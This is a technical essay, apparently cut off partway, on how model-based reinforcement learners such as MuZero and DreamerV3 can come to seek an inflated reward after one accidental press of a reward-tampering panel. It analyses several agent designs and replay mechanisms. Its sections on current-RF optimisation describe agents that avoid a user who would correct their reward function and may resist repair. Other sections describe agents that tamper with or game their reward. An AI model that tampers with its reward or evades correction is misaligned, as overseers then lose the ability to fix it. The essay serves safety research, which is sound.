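# Accidental reward tampering in model-based agents that retrain their reward predictor online

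## Agents that plan with a learned reward head, and reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, including the reward, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Many such agents keep training the reward predictor on the rewards they receive while acting. This is harmless as long as the reward measures what the designer intended. If the agent accidentally reaches a situation that inflates the reward, the predictor may learn the inflated value, and the agent may then plan to return to that situation.

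Suppose a warehouse robot earns +1 for each parcel it delivers and delivers about one parcel every 20 steps, so it averages a reward of 0.05 per step. A service panel is 30 steps away, and the reward reading is +10 on every step in which the robot presses it, even though this moves no parcels. The robot presses the panel once while exploring. Does it go back to delivering parcels, or does it end up staying at the panel permanently?

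The robot discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a steady reward of $r$ per step adds up to $r/(1-0.99) = 100r$. Delivering parcels indefinitely is worth $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. Pressing the panel indefinitely is worth 1,000 to a robot already at the panel, and $0.99^{30} \times 1{,}000$, about 740, to a robot that must first walk the 30 steps there without reward. A reward maximiser that had these figures would leave its parcels at once, but this robot has only one recorded step with a reward of 10. What it does next depends on what its reward head learns from that step.

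### What the robot learns, and how it plans

The number that the robot receives is its observed reward. The number that the designer meant to give is the intended reward, which the robot never sees. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the two as

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the reward function that is actually running at that time, and $\Theta^R_*$ for the one the designer wanted. On a delivery both come to 1. At the panel the observed reward is 10 and the intended reward is 0. Between the world and the number lies the reward process: a program that computes the reward, the sensors that feed it, and in some systems a channel through which people update the program.

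The robot records each step as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It stores transitions in a replay buffer, from which training repeatedly draws batches. The robot uses these batches to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how states follow from actions. The reward head is the part of the world model that predicts the reward of a state or action. An online update trains the reward head further on transitions that the robot collects while it acts. The training target is the observed reward, because the buffer holds no other reward value.

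A reward head predicts the reward of a single step. A separate predictor, the value function (or critic), estimates the discounted sum of future rewards from a state. For the robot among its parcels, a well-trained value function would give about 5.

Agents turn these predictions into behaviour in two ways, one of which is to search at decision time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which works this way. Before every move, MuZero extends hypothetical action sequences inside its model and adds up the predicted rewards along each branch, plus a value estimate for the branch's end. In Atari video games it ran 50 such simulations per move. All the estimates come from the current model parameters, so once a retrained reward head predicts a high reward for the panel, the next search that reaches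 the panel will count that reward.

The other way is to plan beforehand, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls background planning. The agent trains a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action, on imagined rollouts. These are sequences of states and rewards that the world model generates in place of the environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes such an agent, DreamerV3. Its rollouts start from stored states. The policy picks the actions, the reward head supplies the rewards, and the policy and the value function train on the result. When DreamerV3 acts, it samples an action from the policy without lookahead. A change in the reward head therefore affects behaviour only after the value function and the policy have trained on the new imagined rewards.

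DreamerV3's 16-step rollouts are probably a weak safeguard, even though the panel is 30 steps away. The accident left some stored states right beside the panel, and rollouts from those states can reach it. The value function then rises for nearby states, and since every rollout ends with a value estimate, the increase can spread to states further away.

### Reward tampering, and how it differs from gaming

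Pressing the panel is reward tampering. The agent influences the process that produces its reward in a way that makes the observed reward differ from the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering.

In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback people use to train the program. A change counts as tampering if it breaks a condition the designer relied on when expecting the program to match the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two floor tiles flip the sign of the reward for diamonds and for rocks. An optimal reward maximiser uses the tiles to make both give a reward of +1 and then collects everything.

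In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that reaches the program but leaves the program itself unchanged. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car discovers that a bug in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. A second version of the grid world has tiles that add fake diamonds to the agent's view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent does best by covering its view with these diamonds and then going to the goal area.

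In the warehouse example, the robot tampers with the reward function if the panel switches the reward program into a test mode that outputs 10, and with the input if the panel makes the parcel scanner report ten parcels. An engineer repairing the machine needs to know which happened, but the difference doesn't affect how the reward head is trained, because both faults add a transition to the buffer with a 10 in the reward field.

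A badly written reward is a different problem from reward tampering. Suppose the program gives a reward of +1 whenever a parcel lands on the outbound belt, and the robot learns to lift one parcel off the belt and put it back all day. The program and scanner work as built, but the designer wrote the wrong rule. This is gaming, which Everitt and colleagues exclude from reward tampering. The border is not entirely clean, since they also describe input tampering, in which a tampered input makes the reward function return the wrong reward, as a special variety of gaming. The belt trick differs from using the panel because it leaves the relation between the facts and the reading unchanged. A better rule would therefore fix the belt trick, but no rule about parcels helps if a panel can overwrite its output.

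The definition doesn't require a plan. Everitt and colleagues mostly ask when an agent has an incentive to tamper, but an exploratory press breaks the designer's conditions just as a deliberate one does. They also point out that nobody can identify reward function tampering from an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which behavior is off limits. So nothing in the buffer shows that the transition came from the panel. It looks like a lucky step that gave the robot as much reward as it normally gets in 200 steps.

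### Which published agents retrain the reward head online

Such a transition can do lasting damage only if the agent trains on it. MuZero does so in Atari, where it keeps the most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 steps each and trains its reward predictions to match the observed rewards in them. The processes that play the game use the latest copy of the network, which Schrittwieser and colleagues update every 1,000 training steps. They leave out the reward loss for Go, chess and shogi, where the only reward is the final result, so this risk applies to the Atari version.

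DreamerV3 trains its world model, value function and policy concurrently on replayed experience while it interacts with the environment. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) still uses this arrangement, giving DreamerV3 a budget of 1,000 online episodes per environment and a replay buffer that starts either empty or full of demonstrations. Good demonstrations change the buffer's initial contents, but the agent can still add its own transitions afterwards, including tampered ones.

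*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) modifies DreamerV3 but keeps its replay buffer and online training. It shapes the model's internal states through four prediction tasks, including reward prediction, instead of through reconstruction of camera images. An inflated reward could thus distort the robot's representation of the panel as well as the reward predicted for it. The paper aims for robustness to visual distraction and does not discuss tampering.

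Dreamer 4, a later agent of the same family, instead trains without gathering new data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes three training phases. The world model first learns from recorded video, then learns to predict actions and rewards from a fixed dataset. In the last phase, the policy improves on imagined rollouts that the reward head scores, and only the policy and the value function change. A variant that trains the whole network in this phase has to keep applying the reward loss, but it gathers no new data either. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training.

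If the warehouse robot worked like Dreamer 4, it would learn nothing from an accidental press in daily use, because it would not train on data from that use. The reward head would still learn from any tampered transition already in the dataset, and the policy could then learn in imagination to seek the panel. The design prevents the robot from confirming the reward head's prediction through further visits during training, but only until somebody resumes training on data from the robot's own operation.

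*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) freezes even more. It starts from a robot policy that turns random noise into movements, and trains only a small module that chooses the noise, along with the value function needed for that training. The world model, the original policy and the success classifiers stay frozen. The success classifiers are networks that predict from a state of the world model whether the task has succeeded, and their output serves as the reward. On a real Franka robot arm, the classifiers were trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, and the module learned three tasks entirely inside the world model. On the simulated benchmark CALVIN, average success over eight tasks rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. An agent can evidently improve with a frozen reward predictor, at least on tasks that the classifiers and the world model already cover.

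In the same paper, the experiment on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, is exposed to tampering. The world model was too inaccurate there for learning new tasks, so the module learned from the environment's own reward through a replay buffer, without a success classifier. Elsewhere, Tharwat and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the robot's actions close to those of the original policy, to stop the module from exploiting errors in the world model. They switch it off on LIBERO, arguing that the reward there is real and leaves nothing to exploit. This argument is sound for model errors, but it would fail for the warehouse robot, because its environment actually returns a 10.

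| Agent | What the reward head trains on | When | How the planner uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (Atari) | Observed rewards in recent stored sequences | Throughout, while the agent plays | Tree search adds up predicted rewards before each move |
| DreamerV3 | Observed rewards in the replay buffer | Throughout, while the agent acts | Predicted rewards score the imagined rollouts that train the policy |
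| MuDreamer | Observed rewards in the replay buffer | Throughout, while the agent acts | As in DreamerV3 |
| Dreamer 4 | Rewards in a fixed dataset | Before the policy trains in imagination; then frozen, except in the whole-network variant | Predicted rewards score imagined rollouts |
| Dream to Remember (real robot) | Demonstrations, through success classifiers | Before adaptation; then frozen | Classifiers judge success in imagined rollouts |
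| Dream to Remember (LIBERO) | No reward head | Not applicable | The value function learns from observed reward directly |

In the first two rows, as in the last, the reward head is not the only component that trains on stored rewards. In Atari, MuZero's value function trains on targets that sum ten steps of observed reward and then add an estimate of the return after that. DreamerV3's value function trains mainly on imagined rollouts, with a weight of 1, but Hafner and colleagues also train it on stored trajectories and their stored rewards, with a weight of 0.3. The reward of 10 from the panel can therefore raise the value of nearby states without passing through the reward head. Freezing the head in either agent without changing the value targets would block only one of these two routes.

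### The loop in four steps

For an agent that retrains its reward head online, the path from one accident to a habit runs as follows.

1. The event. The robot presses the panel, and a transition with an observed reward of 10 and an intended reward of 0 enters the replay buffer. No forecast of high reward has to precede this. DreamerV3 samples its actions and trains with a bonus for varied behaviour, and MuZero in Atari samples its moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, so both sometimes do things that their predictions do not favour.

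2. The retrained head. Training draws the transition from the buffer, and the predicted reward for pressing the panel moves from somewhere near 0 towards 10. How far it moves depends on the loss function and on how often the transition comes up in a batch.

3. The changed plan. The search, or the policy that trains on imagined rollouts, now weighs the panel against the parcels. If the predicted return from the panel, discounted over the 30-step walk, exceeds the 5 that parcels are worth, the plan changes.

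4. New visits. The robot walks to the panel and presses it, and the reading is 10 again. Each press adds a transition that agrees with the prediction, and the next online update trains on more of them than the last.

Tampering differs from an ordinary prediction error at the fourth step. If the reward head had merely overrated an empty corner of the warehouse, the robot would go there and receive no reward, and the next updates would lower the prediction. At the panel, the robot receives the reward that the head predicted, so the head's error on new data shrinks. That error is the only measure available inside the training loop, so the model appears to be improving.

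## What planning with the current reward head prevents, and what it does not

A planning agent scores possible futures with the reward head it has when it plans. The main argument that such an agent will leave its reward process alone rests on this fact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) argues that an agent which evaluates future outcomes with its current reward model has no incentive to change that model or to manipulate the register where the computer stores the reward. The warehouse robot fits this description before its accident. Its reward head predicts +1 for a delivery and about 0 for pressing the panel, so a plan to walk over and press the panel scores about 0, even though the robot would get a reading of 10 there.

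Leike and colleagues instead train the reward model on a user's feedback, and the model then supplies the reward. In that setup, pressing a panel could change the model only by first changing the user's judgement. The warehouse robot trains its reward head on the reading itself, which pressing the panel does change.

### Current-reward optimisation

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His agents were to judge simulated futures with the reward function they had at the time. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At time $k$, with $m$ as the last step, the two kinds of agent maximise the expected values of different sums:

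$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-RF: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be running when it reaches that state, so it can raise its total score by changing that function. The current-RF agent scores every future state with $\Theta^R_k$, the function running when it plans, which its next action cannot change.

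The agent's later actions complicate this, because it will choose them with whatever reward function it has by then. An agent might push rocks into a goal area, have its reward function changed, and then spend its time removing them. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent, and distinguish two ways of planning. A TI-considering agent (TI for time-inconsistency) predicts which reward function it will have at each later step and what it will then do. It works backwards from the last action, solving each step for every possible state and reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions with its present reward function, so it only has to predict states.

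Three assumptions about the reward function determine what either agent gains by influencing it. The function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is state-based if the reward for a state depends only on that state, not on which reward function is running when the agent reaches it. It is uninformative if the agent can't learn anything from it about how the world will behave.

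Everitt and colleagues then make two claims about instrumental goals, which are events that an agent can cause and that raise its reward. If the reward function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it (their Claim 3). If the function is also uninformative, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for it is to preserve it (Claim 2). These assumptions can fail in practice. An agent whose reward function is visible to others might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also change its reward function just to see how the user reacts, if the reaction is informative.

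The three agents behave differently in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world where the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. A user stands in the agent's way and corrects the function if the agent passes. This version also has the two tiles that flip the rewards, and an optimal standard agent uses them as before. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks, because being corrected would lead to less reward under its current reward function. An optimal TI-ignoring agent does not try to avoid the user and has no reason to use the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds as intended.

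### How the accident gets past the argument

The two claims are about what an agent has reason to bring about, but an exploratory press can happen without the agent having a reason for it. For the warehouse robot, the important question is whether it would make any effort to prevent such a press.

A TI-ignoring robot expects an accidental press to waste one step, after which it would return to the parcels. This lowers the value it expects from its future from 5 to 4.95. It therefore won't plan to press the panel, but it will make very little effort to avoid pressing it by accident.

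A TI-considering robot could plan quite differently. If it foresees that one press will retrain its head and that it will then stay at the panel, it expects to lose nearly all of the 5 by pressing, because its present head gives no credit for time spent there. If its usual route passes the panel and a detour adds ten steps, taking the detour reduces the value of its future to $0.99^{10} \times 5$, about 4.52. The detour is worth taking if the usual route has more than about a 10% chance of leading to a press from which the robot never recovers.

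This foresight would require the robot to predict both that the panel will produce a reading of 10, while its own reward head still gives the panel 0, and how training on that reading will change the head. MuZero and DreamerV3 make neither prediction. Their world models predict what happens in the environment but not the later weights of their own networks, so both agents are TI-ignoring for this purpose. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change the function.

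After the robot has pressed the panel and retrained, its current head is the inflated one. If that head predicts 10 for each press, the panel scores about 740 and the parcels about 5. The robot is still following the recommendation to plan with its current head, but it now tampers on purpose.

The deeper problem is that a reward head forecasts the reward reading, whereas the agent in the formal argument can apply the reward function itself to any state it imagines. Suppose the panel puts the reward program into test mode only while the robot is pressing. If the robot could afterwards run the ordinary program on an imagined future at the panel, it would get 0, because no parcel moves, and it would go back to work. The reward head instead learns the 10 as if it were a property of the place, although it came from a change in the program. This in effect breaks the state-based assumption.

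In the pseudo-code from Everitt and colleagues, the TI-ignoring agent predicts future states and applies the present reward function to them. The standard agent, which may well have an instrumental goal to tamper, predicts future rewards. A head trained on observed reward matches the standard agent. Before the accident, the two agents choose the same plans because the data contain no tampered reward. One tampered transition is enough to make their plans differ, provided that training attributes the reward of 10 to the panel.

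| Agent | Rocks and diamonds | Panel before any press | Panel once the head predicts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the tiles and collects everything | Seeks it if it can predict the reading | Seeks it |
| TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds | Treats a press as one wasted step | Seeks it, but doesn't resist repair |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles and collects rocks | Avoids it if it foresees the retraining | Seeks it, and may resist repair |

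The last column shows a drawback of the TI-considering design. The agent protects whatever reward function it currently has, including a corrupted one. It therefore has the same reason to avoid an engineer who comes to delete the tampered transitions as it has to walk around the user in the grid world. Although this design is better at preventing accidental tampering, it may make the tampering harder to undo once it has happened.

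### Why observed reward can't settle the matter

Even a cleverer robot would need further assumptions to work out that the panel's 10 is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that without them, the robot can't solve the problem by treating the observed reward as evidence about the intended reward and maximising its best estimate of the latter. The paper defines a corrupt-reward Markov decision process (MDP) by adding a corruption function $C_s$ to an ordinary MDP. In each state $s$, the function turns the intended reward $\dot R(s)$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$.

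In a simplified warehouse, the robot spends each step at either the belt or the panel, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The robot observes a reward of 0.6 at the belt and 1 at the panel. Two different worlds would produce these readings.

| | Belt, intended | Belt, observed | Panel, intended | Panel, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| World B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

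In world A, the belt reading is accurate and the panel reading is corrupt. In world B, every intended reward $x$ becomes $1-x$, and the corruption function changes so that the readings stay the same, so the panel is valuable and the belt reading is slightly too high.

Because the robot receives the same readings in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction $f$ of its time at the panel, it loses $0.6f$ of intended reward per step in world A, where it should have stayed at the belt, and $0.6(1-f)$ in world B, where it should have stayed at the panel. The larger of these losses is always at least 0.3. The worst possible policy loses 0.6, so no method of learning from the readings can guarantee less than half the worst possible loss.

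The general theorem has the same form. A policy's regret is how much less intended reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. If every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem and find it unsurprising, because under unrestricted corruption the readings have no fixed connection to the intended reward.

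Any engineer would reject World B as far-fetched because she knows what the panel is, but the robot's buffer doesn't contain that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues also test whether milder conditions are enough by letting the agent reach every state and stay wherever it likes, making high rewards common, and allowing only a few corrupt states. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises its estimate of the intended reward. For both agents they construct a set of environments, with at most two corrupt states in each, in which the long-run worst-case regret per step is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

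The Bayesian agent fails because, after looking at every state, it settles on the one that seems best under its prior. The set contains another environment with the same readings in which that state has the lowest intended reward and some unpromising state has the highest. This worst-case result shows that trying to infer the intended reward is not a safeguard in itself, though it doesn't imply that a Bayesian robot would usually fail. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other reading can contradict an inflated one. Decoupled feedback removes this limitation by letting the agent learn about a state's reward without being in that state.

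The later paper on reward tampering reaches a related conclusion about agents that infer the intended reward from user-supplied data. Such an agent needs a rule for how the data depend on the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from experience, because the intended reward never appears there. The designer has to supply the rule, and a rule that describes a sensible user will not describe data that the agent has tampered with.

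### Learning that depends on the agent's own actions

The no-free-lunch theorem does not address how the agent's behaviour affects what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies this for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final.

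If both parents are bound to give the same answer, asking simply reveals a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment $\mu$ alone, and after a complete history $h$ the agent's probability for a reward function $R$ is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

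The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they have no other effect on what it learns.

A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same for every policy. The child's process is unriggable if each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, since neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the career when the parents would disagree. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

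Armstrong and colleagues put this choice into a small grid world and trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and every turn cost 0.1. Both parents would have said "doctor", so the doctor's reward function was the correct one. Until the agent asked, it scored outcomes by an equal mixture of the two reward functions, so it learned not to ask and went straight for the money. This earned it $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ under the mixture but −0.1 under the correct function. A second agent, with an uninfluenceable learning process, took the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

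The warehouse robot's online updates are also riggable. The reward head ends up predicting low reward at the panel if the robot's policy never goes near it, and high reward if the policy presses it. The agents in the experiment exploit this deliberately because they maximise reward under the function they will end up with. Planning with the current head removes that motive, but the process stays riggable, and a random press can still raise the predicted reward.

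Armstrong and colleagues propose making a learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message gives it no information about the one it is supposed to follow. For the robot, the default could be a scripted delivery round that never touches the panel. This approach requires the designer to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

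Value reinforcement learning, a design from 2016, has the agent use the reward signal to learn a utility function, which rates how good outcomes are. The agent maximises utility instead of the signal, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper. The constraint refers only to the agent's own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering. But the design probably does little to prevent a first accident. Before the robot has pressed the panel, it has no beliefs about the panel's effect on the reading that would make the constraint exclude a press. After the press, the robot has to interpret the 10 as either great value or a fault, and its interpretation depends on the assumptions the designer built in, as the two mirrored worlds show.

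### Reward acts only through events that occur

A different line of argument suggests that the danger is smaller than talk of reward maximisers implies. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't produce such agents by default, because reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. The standard formula for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, supports this:

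$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken, and $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode. In practice, training estimates this average from the episodes the agent has played. If none of them contains a press of the panel, the panel's reward of 10 never enters the estimate, so the robot isn't trained to tamper, however large the reward would be.

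This is correct, and it also applies to reward heads. A head trains on transitions that occurred, so it can't learn the panel's reading from a press that never happened. It could still generalise badly and predict too high a reward for the panel, which could lead the robot there, but that would be an ordinary prediction error that happened to lead to a tampered state.

The argument is less helpful after the first press. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no world model to plan with. One press makes such an agent somewhat more likely to press again when it is next at the panel, whereas a planner whose reward head predicts an inflated reward for pressing can set out for the panel from the other side of the warehouse. DreamerV3 combines the two cases by training its policy with a policy gradient on imagined rollouts. After a single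 real press, the policy can be trained on thousands of imagined presses, with the reward head assigning the inflated reward to each.

Much of the risk therefore comes from exploration. Planning with an uninflated head keeps the robot from choosing the panel, but random actions can still press it, and the chance that one does grows over a long training run. Suppose the chance of an accidental press is one in ten million per step. Over 25 million steps, as many as MuZero's Atari buffer holds, the chance of at least one press is about 92%.

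More thorough exploration makes this worse. Everitt and colleagues note that simple Q-learning converges in the limit to the policy that is best by observed reward. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and an agent that does this will eventually find any tampered state within its reach. A designer who relies on this convergence therefore can't also rely on the agent never finding the panel.

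If the designer knows about the panel, the simplest precaution is to stop the robot from pressing it, even at random. Leike and colleagues observe that blocking an action can work better than penalising it, because a larger reward later can outweigh the penalty. At the panel, ten more presses would make up for a penalty of 100 on the first. If nobody has noticed the panel, the designer can only make the first press less likely, by having the robot explore less or only in places that people have checked. Both also reduce the robot's chances of finding a better way to deliver parcels.

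## Whether the reward head learns from one accidental event

A random press of the panel adds one transition with a reward of 10 to a replay buffer that may hold millions. The reward head may then predict 10 for the panel or something close to 0, depending on how often training samples that transition, how the loss treats a rare large reward, and whether the head's inputs distinguish pressing the panel from walking past it. Published agents differ widely in these respects, and two versions of DreamerV3 could give predictions that differ by a factor of four from the same data.

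### How often training draws one transition

Write $k$ for the replay ratio, the number of stored transitions that the agent trains on for each new step, and $N$ for the capacity of the buffer. A full first-in-first-out buffer discards its oldest transition at every step, so the press stays for $N$ steps. Under uniform sampling, each draw picks the press with probability $1/N$. The expected number of draws over its whole stay is

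$$N \times k \times \frac{1}{N} = k.$$

The buffer's capacity doesn't change the expected number of times training draws the press. A buffer ten times as large keeps the press ten times as long, but training is a tenth as likely to draw it at any moment.

A press early in training gets more draws, because the buffer is still filling and each draw chooses among fewer transitions. Suppose the press happens at step $t_0$. At a later step $t$ the buffer holds $t$ transitions, so training draws the press $k/t$ times on average at that step. This continues until the buffer is full at step $N$. The press then stays for another $t_0$ steps, with $k/N$ expected draws at each:

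$$\int_{t_0}^{N} \frac{k}{t}\,dt + t_0\,\frac{k}{N} = k\left(\ln\frac{N}{t_0} + \frac{t_0}{N}\right).$$

For $t_0 = 1{,}000$ and $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, the expected number of draws is about $6.9k$. If the run ends at step $T$ before the buffer is full, the expected number is $k \ln(T/t_0)$. A press halfway through such a run is drawn only about $0.69k$ times, and a press near the end is drawn almost never.

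Hafner and colleagues set the replay ratio separately for each benchmark, from 32 on Minecraft and the full Atari benchmark to 512 on robot control tasks and 1,024 on a collection of small diagnostic tasks. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), which reuses the settings of the first version of DreamerV3, lists a first-in-first-out buffer of one million steps. The April 2024 revision of DreamerV3 raised the capacity to five million. The table applies the formulas above to three of the revised agent's settings, assuming the oldest steps still leave the buffer first.

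| DreamerV3 setting | Replay ratio | Agent steps in the run | Expected draws, press at step 1,000 | Expected draws, press halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 32 | 100 million | 273 | 32 |
| Atari, short benchmark | 128 | 100,000 | 589 | 89 |
| Robot control from joint readings | 512 | 250,000 | 2,827 | 355 |

Papers define "replay ratio" differently. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it usually means the number of gradient steps (adjustments of the network's parameters) per environment step, which differs from DreamerV3's definition. DreamerV3 trains on batches of 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps, so its ratio of 32 means one gradient step for every 32 steps the agent takes. Under the usual definition, $k$ is the ratio multiplied by the number of steps in a batch. With DreamerV3's batches, a ratio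 of 1 would then mean 1,024 expected draws of the press rather than one.

Some agents sample recent data more often. If the chance of a draw depends only on a transition's age, the expected number of draws per transition over a long run is still $k$, but they come sooner. The number stays the same because training makes $k$ draws per new transition and every transition passes through the same ages. If the chance decays exponentially with a time constant of 10,000 steps, about 95% of the draws of the press come within 30,000 steps. The head would learn from the press quickly and, if no more presses followed, could also forget it quickly. Recency weighting also reduces the advantage of early events. A press at step 100,000 would get about $k$ draws, compared with $2.4k$ under uniform sampling from a buffer of a million.

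DreamerV3 has a mild form of this. In the revised version, each batch starts with sequences that have just arrived from the environment, and the rest are sampled uniformly from the buffer. The reward head should therefore train on the press almost immediately, however large the buffer is.

Early data can also have a lasting effect for reasons other than the number of times it is sampled. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions and then let it train normally. The agent learned very little from the far larger amount of data that followed. They remedied this by reinitialising some or all of the network at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used these resets to train at much higher replay ratios, and Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) found that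 model-based agents benefited from resetting the world model but not from resetting the policy. None of this work is about tampering, and a reset would give the warehouse robot little protection. It would erase what the reward head had learned from the press, but the new head could learn the same thing from the transition, which would still be in the buffer.

Builders also have a good reason to choose a high ratio. Hafner and colleagues tested several ratios on the survival game Crafter and on a 3D navigation task, and DreamerV3's performance improved predictably as the ratio rose. Raising the ratio also proportionally increases the number of times a tampered transition is drawn.

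### Prioritised replay

Uniform sampling treats the press like any other transition. Prioritised replay instead draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}},$$

where the priority $p_i$ is usually the size of some prediction error, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly priorities count. With $\alpha = 0.6$, training draws a transition whose error is 100 times the typical one about $100^{0.6} \approx 16$ times as often. A reward of 10 where the head expected 0 is the kind of transition this method was designed to find. If the agent keeps its priorities up to date, the extra draws decrease as the error shrinks, but by then the head has learned the inflated reward.

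MuZero uses prioritised replay in Atari, with two differences that matter for the press. The priority is the gap between the value the search estimated and the return the agent then observed over the next ten steps, so a surprising reward raises the priority of the states leading up to it. Schrittwieser and colleagues also give frequently drawn samples less weight by multiplying each loss by $1/(N P(i))$, where $N$ is the number of stored states. They use an exponent of 1 and apply this correction in full.

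Standard MuZero draws 0.1 samples per stored state, and each sample trains the reward prediction on the five steps that follow. Under uniform sampling, the press would enter the reward loss 0.5 times on average, with a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) of never entering it. If the states just before the press have value errors 100 times the typical size, the press instead enters the loss about 50 times, each time with a hundredth of the normal weight. The expected total weight is still 0.5, but the chance that training misses the press is practically zero. So full correction removes the average bias towards the press, but the robot no longer has a 61% chance of never learning from it. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reuses data more heavily, draws 2.0 samples per state, which raises the average under uniform sampling from 0.5 to 10.

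With other replay priorities, the agent can keep oversampling a tampered transition for longer. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) scores stored trajectories by their return, the error in reconstructing camera images, and the value error. The two errors should fall as the agent learns about the panel, but the return is computed from the stored rewards, so a trajectory that contains a reward of 10 keeps its high return for as long as it stays in the buffer. The same paper describes Curious Replay, which favours trajectories that the world model predicts badly. The extra sampling of a tampered trajectory would probably stop once the model could predict the panel.

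Evidence is mixed on how much performance an agent loses by sampling uniformly. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a continuous-control agent that plans by comparing short action sequences in a learned model. Hansen, Su and Wang replaced the prioritised replay used in its predecessor with uniform sampling and saw no significant change in results. Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay improved DreamerV3, but chose uniform sampling because it is easier to implement. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports that prioritised replay was one of three components that significantly improved its agent. An engineer worried about tampering can drop prioritised replay, but should expect to lose some performance on some tasks.

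### How the reward loss treats a rare large reward

Suppose the robot's camera is too coarse to show whether its arm touches the panel, and nothing else in the head's input distinguishes a press from an ordinary pass. The buffer contains one press with a reward of 10 and 99 passes with a reward of 0. The head has to make the same prediction $p$ for all 100, and the loss determines $p$.

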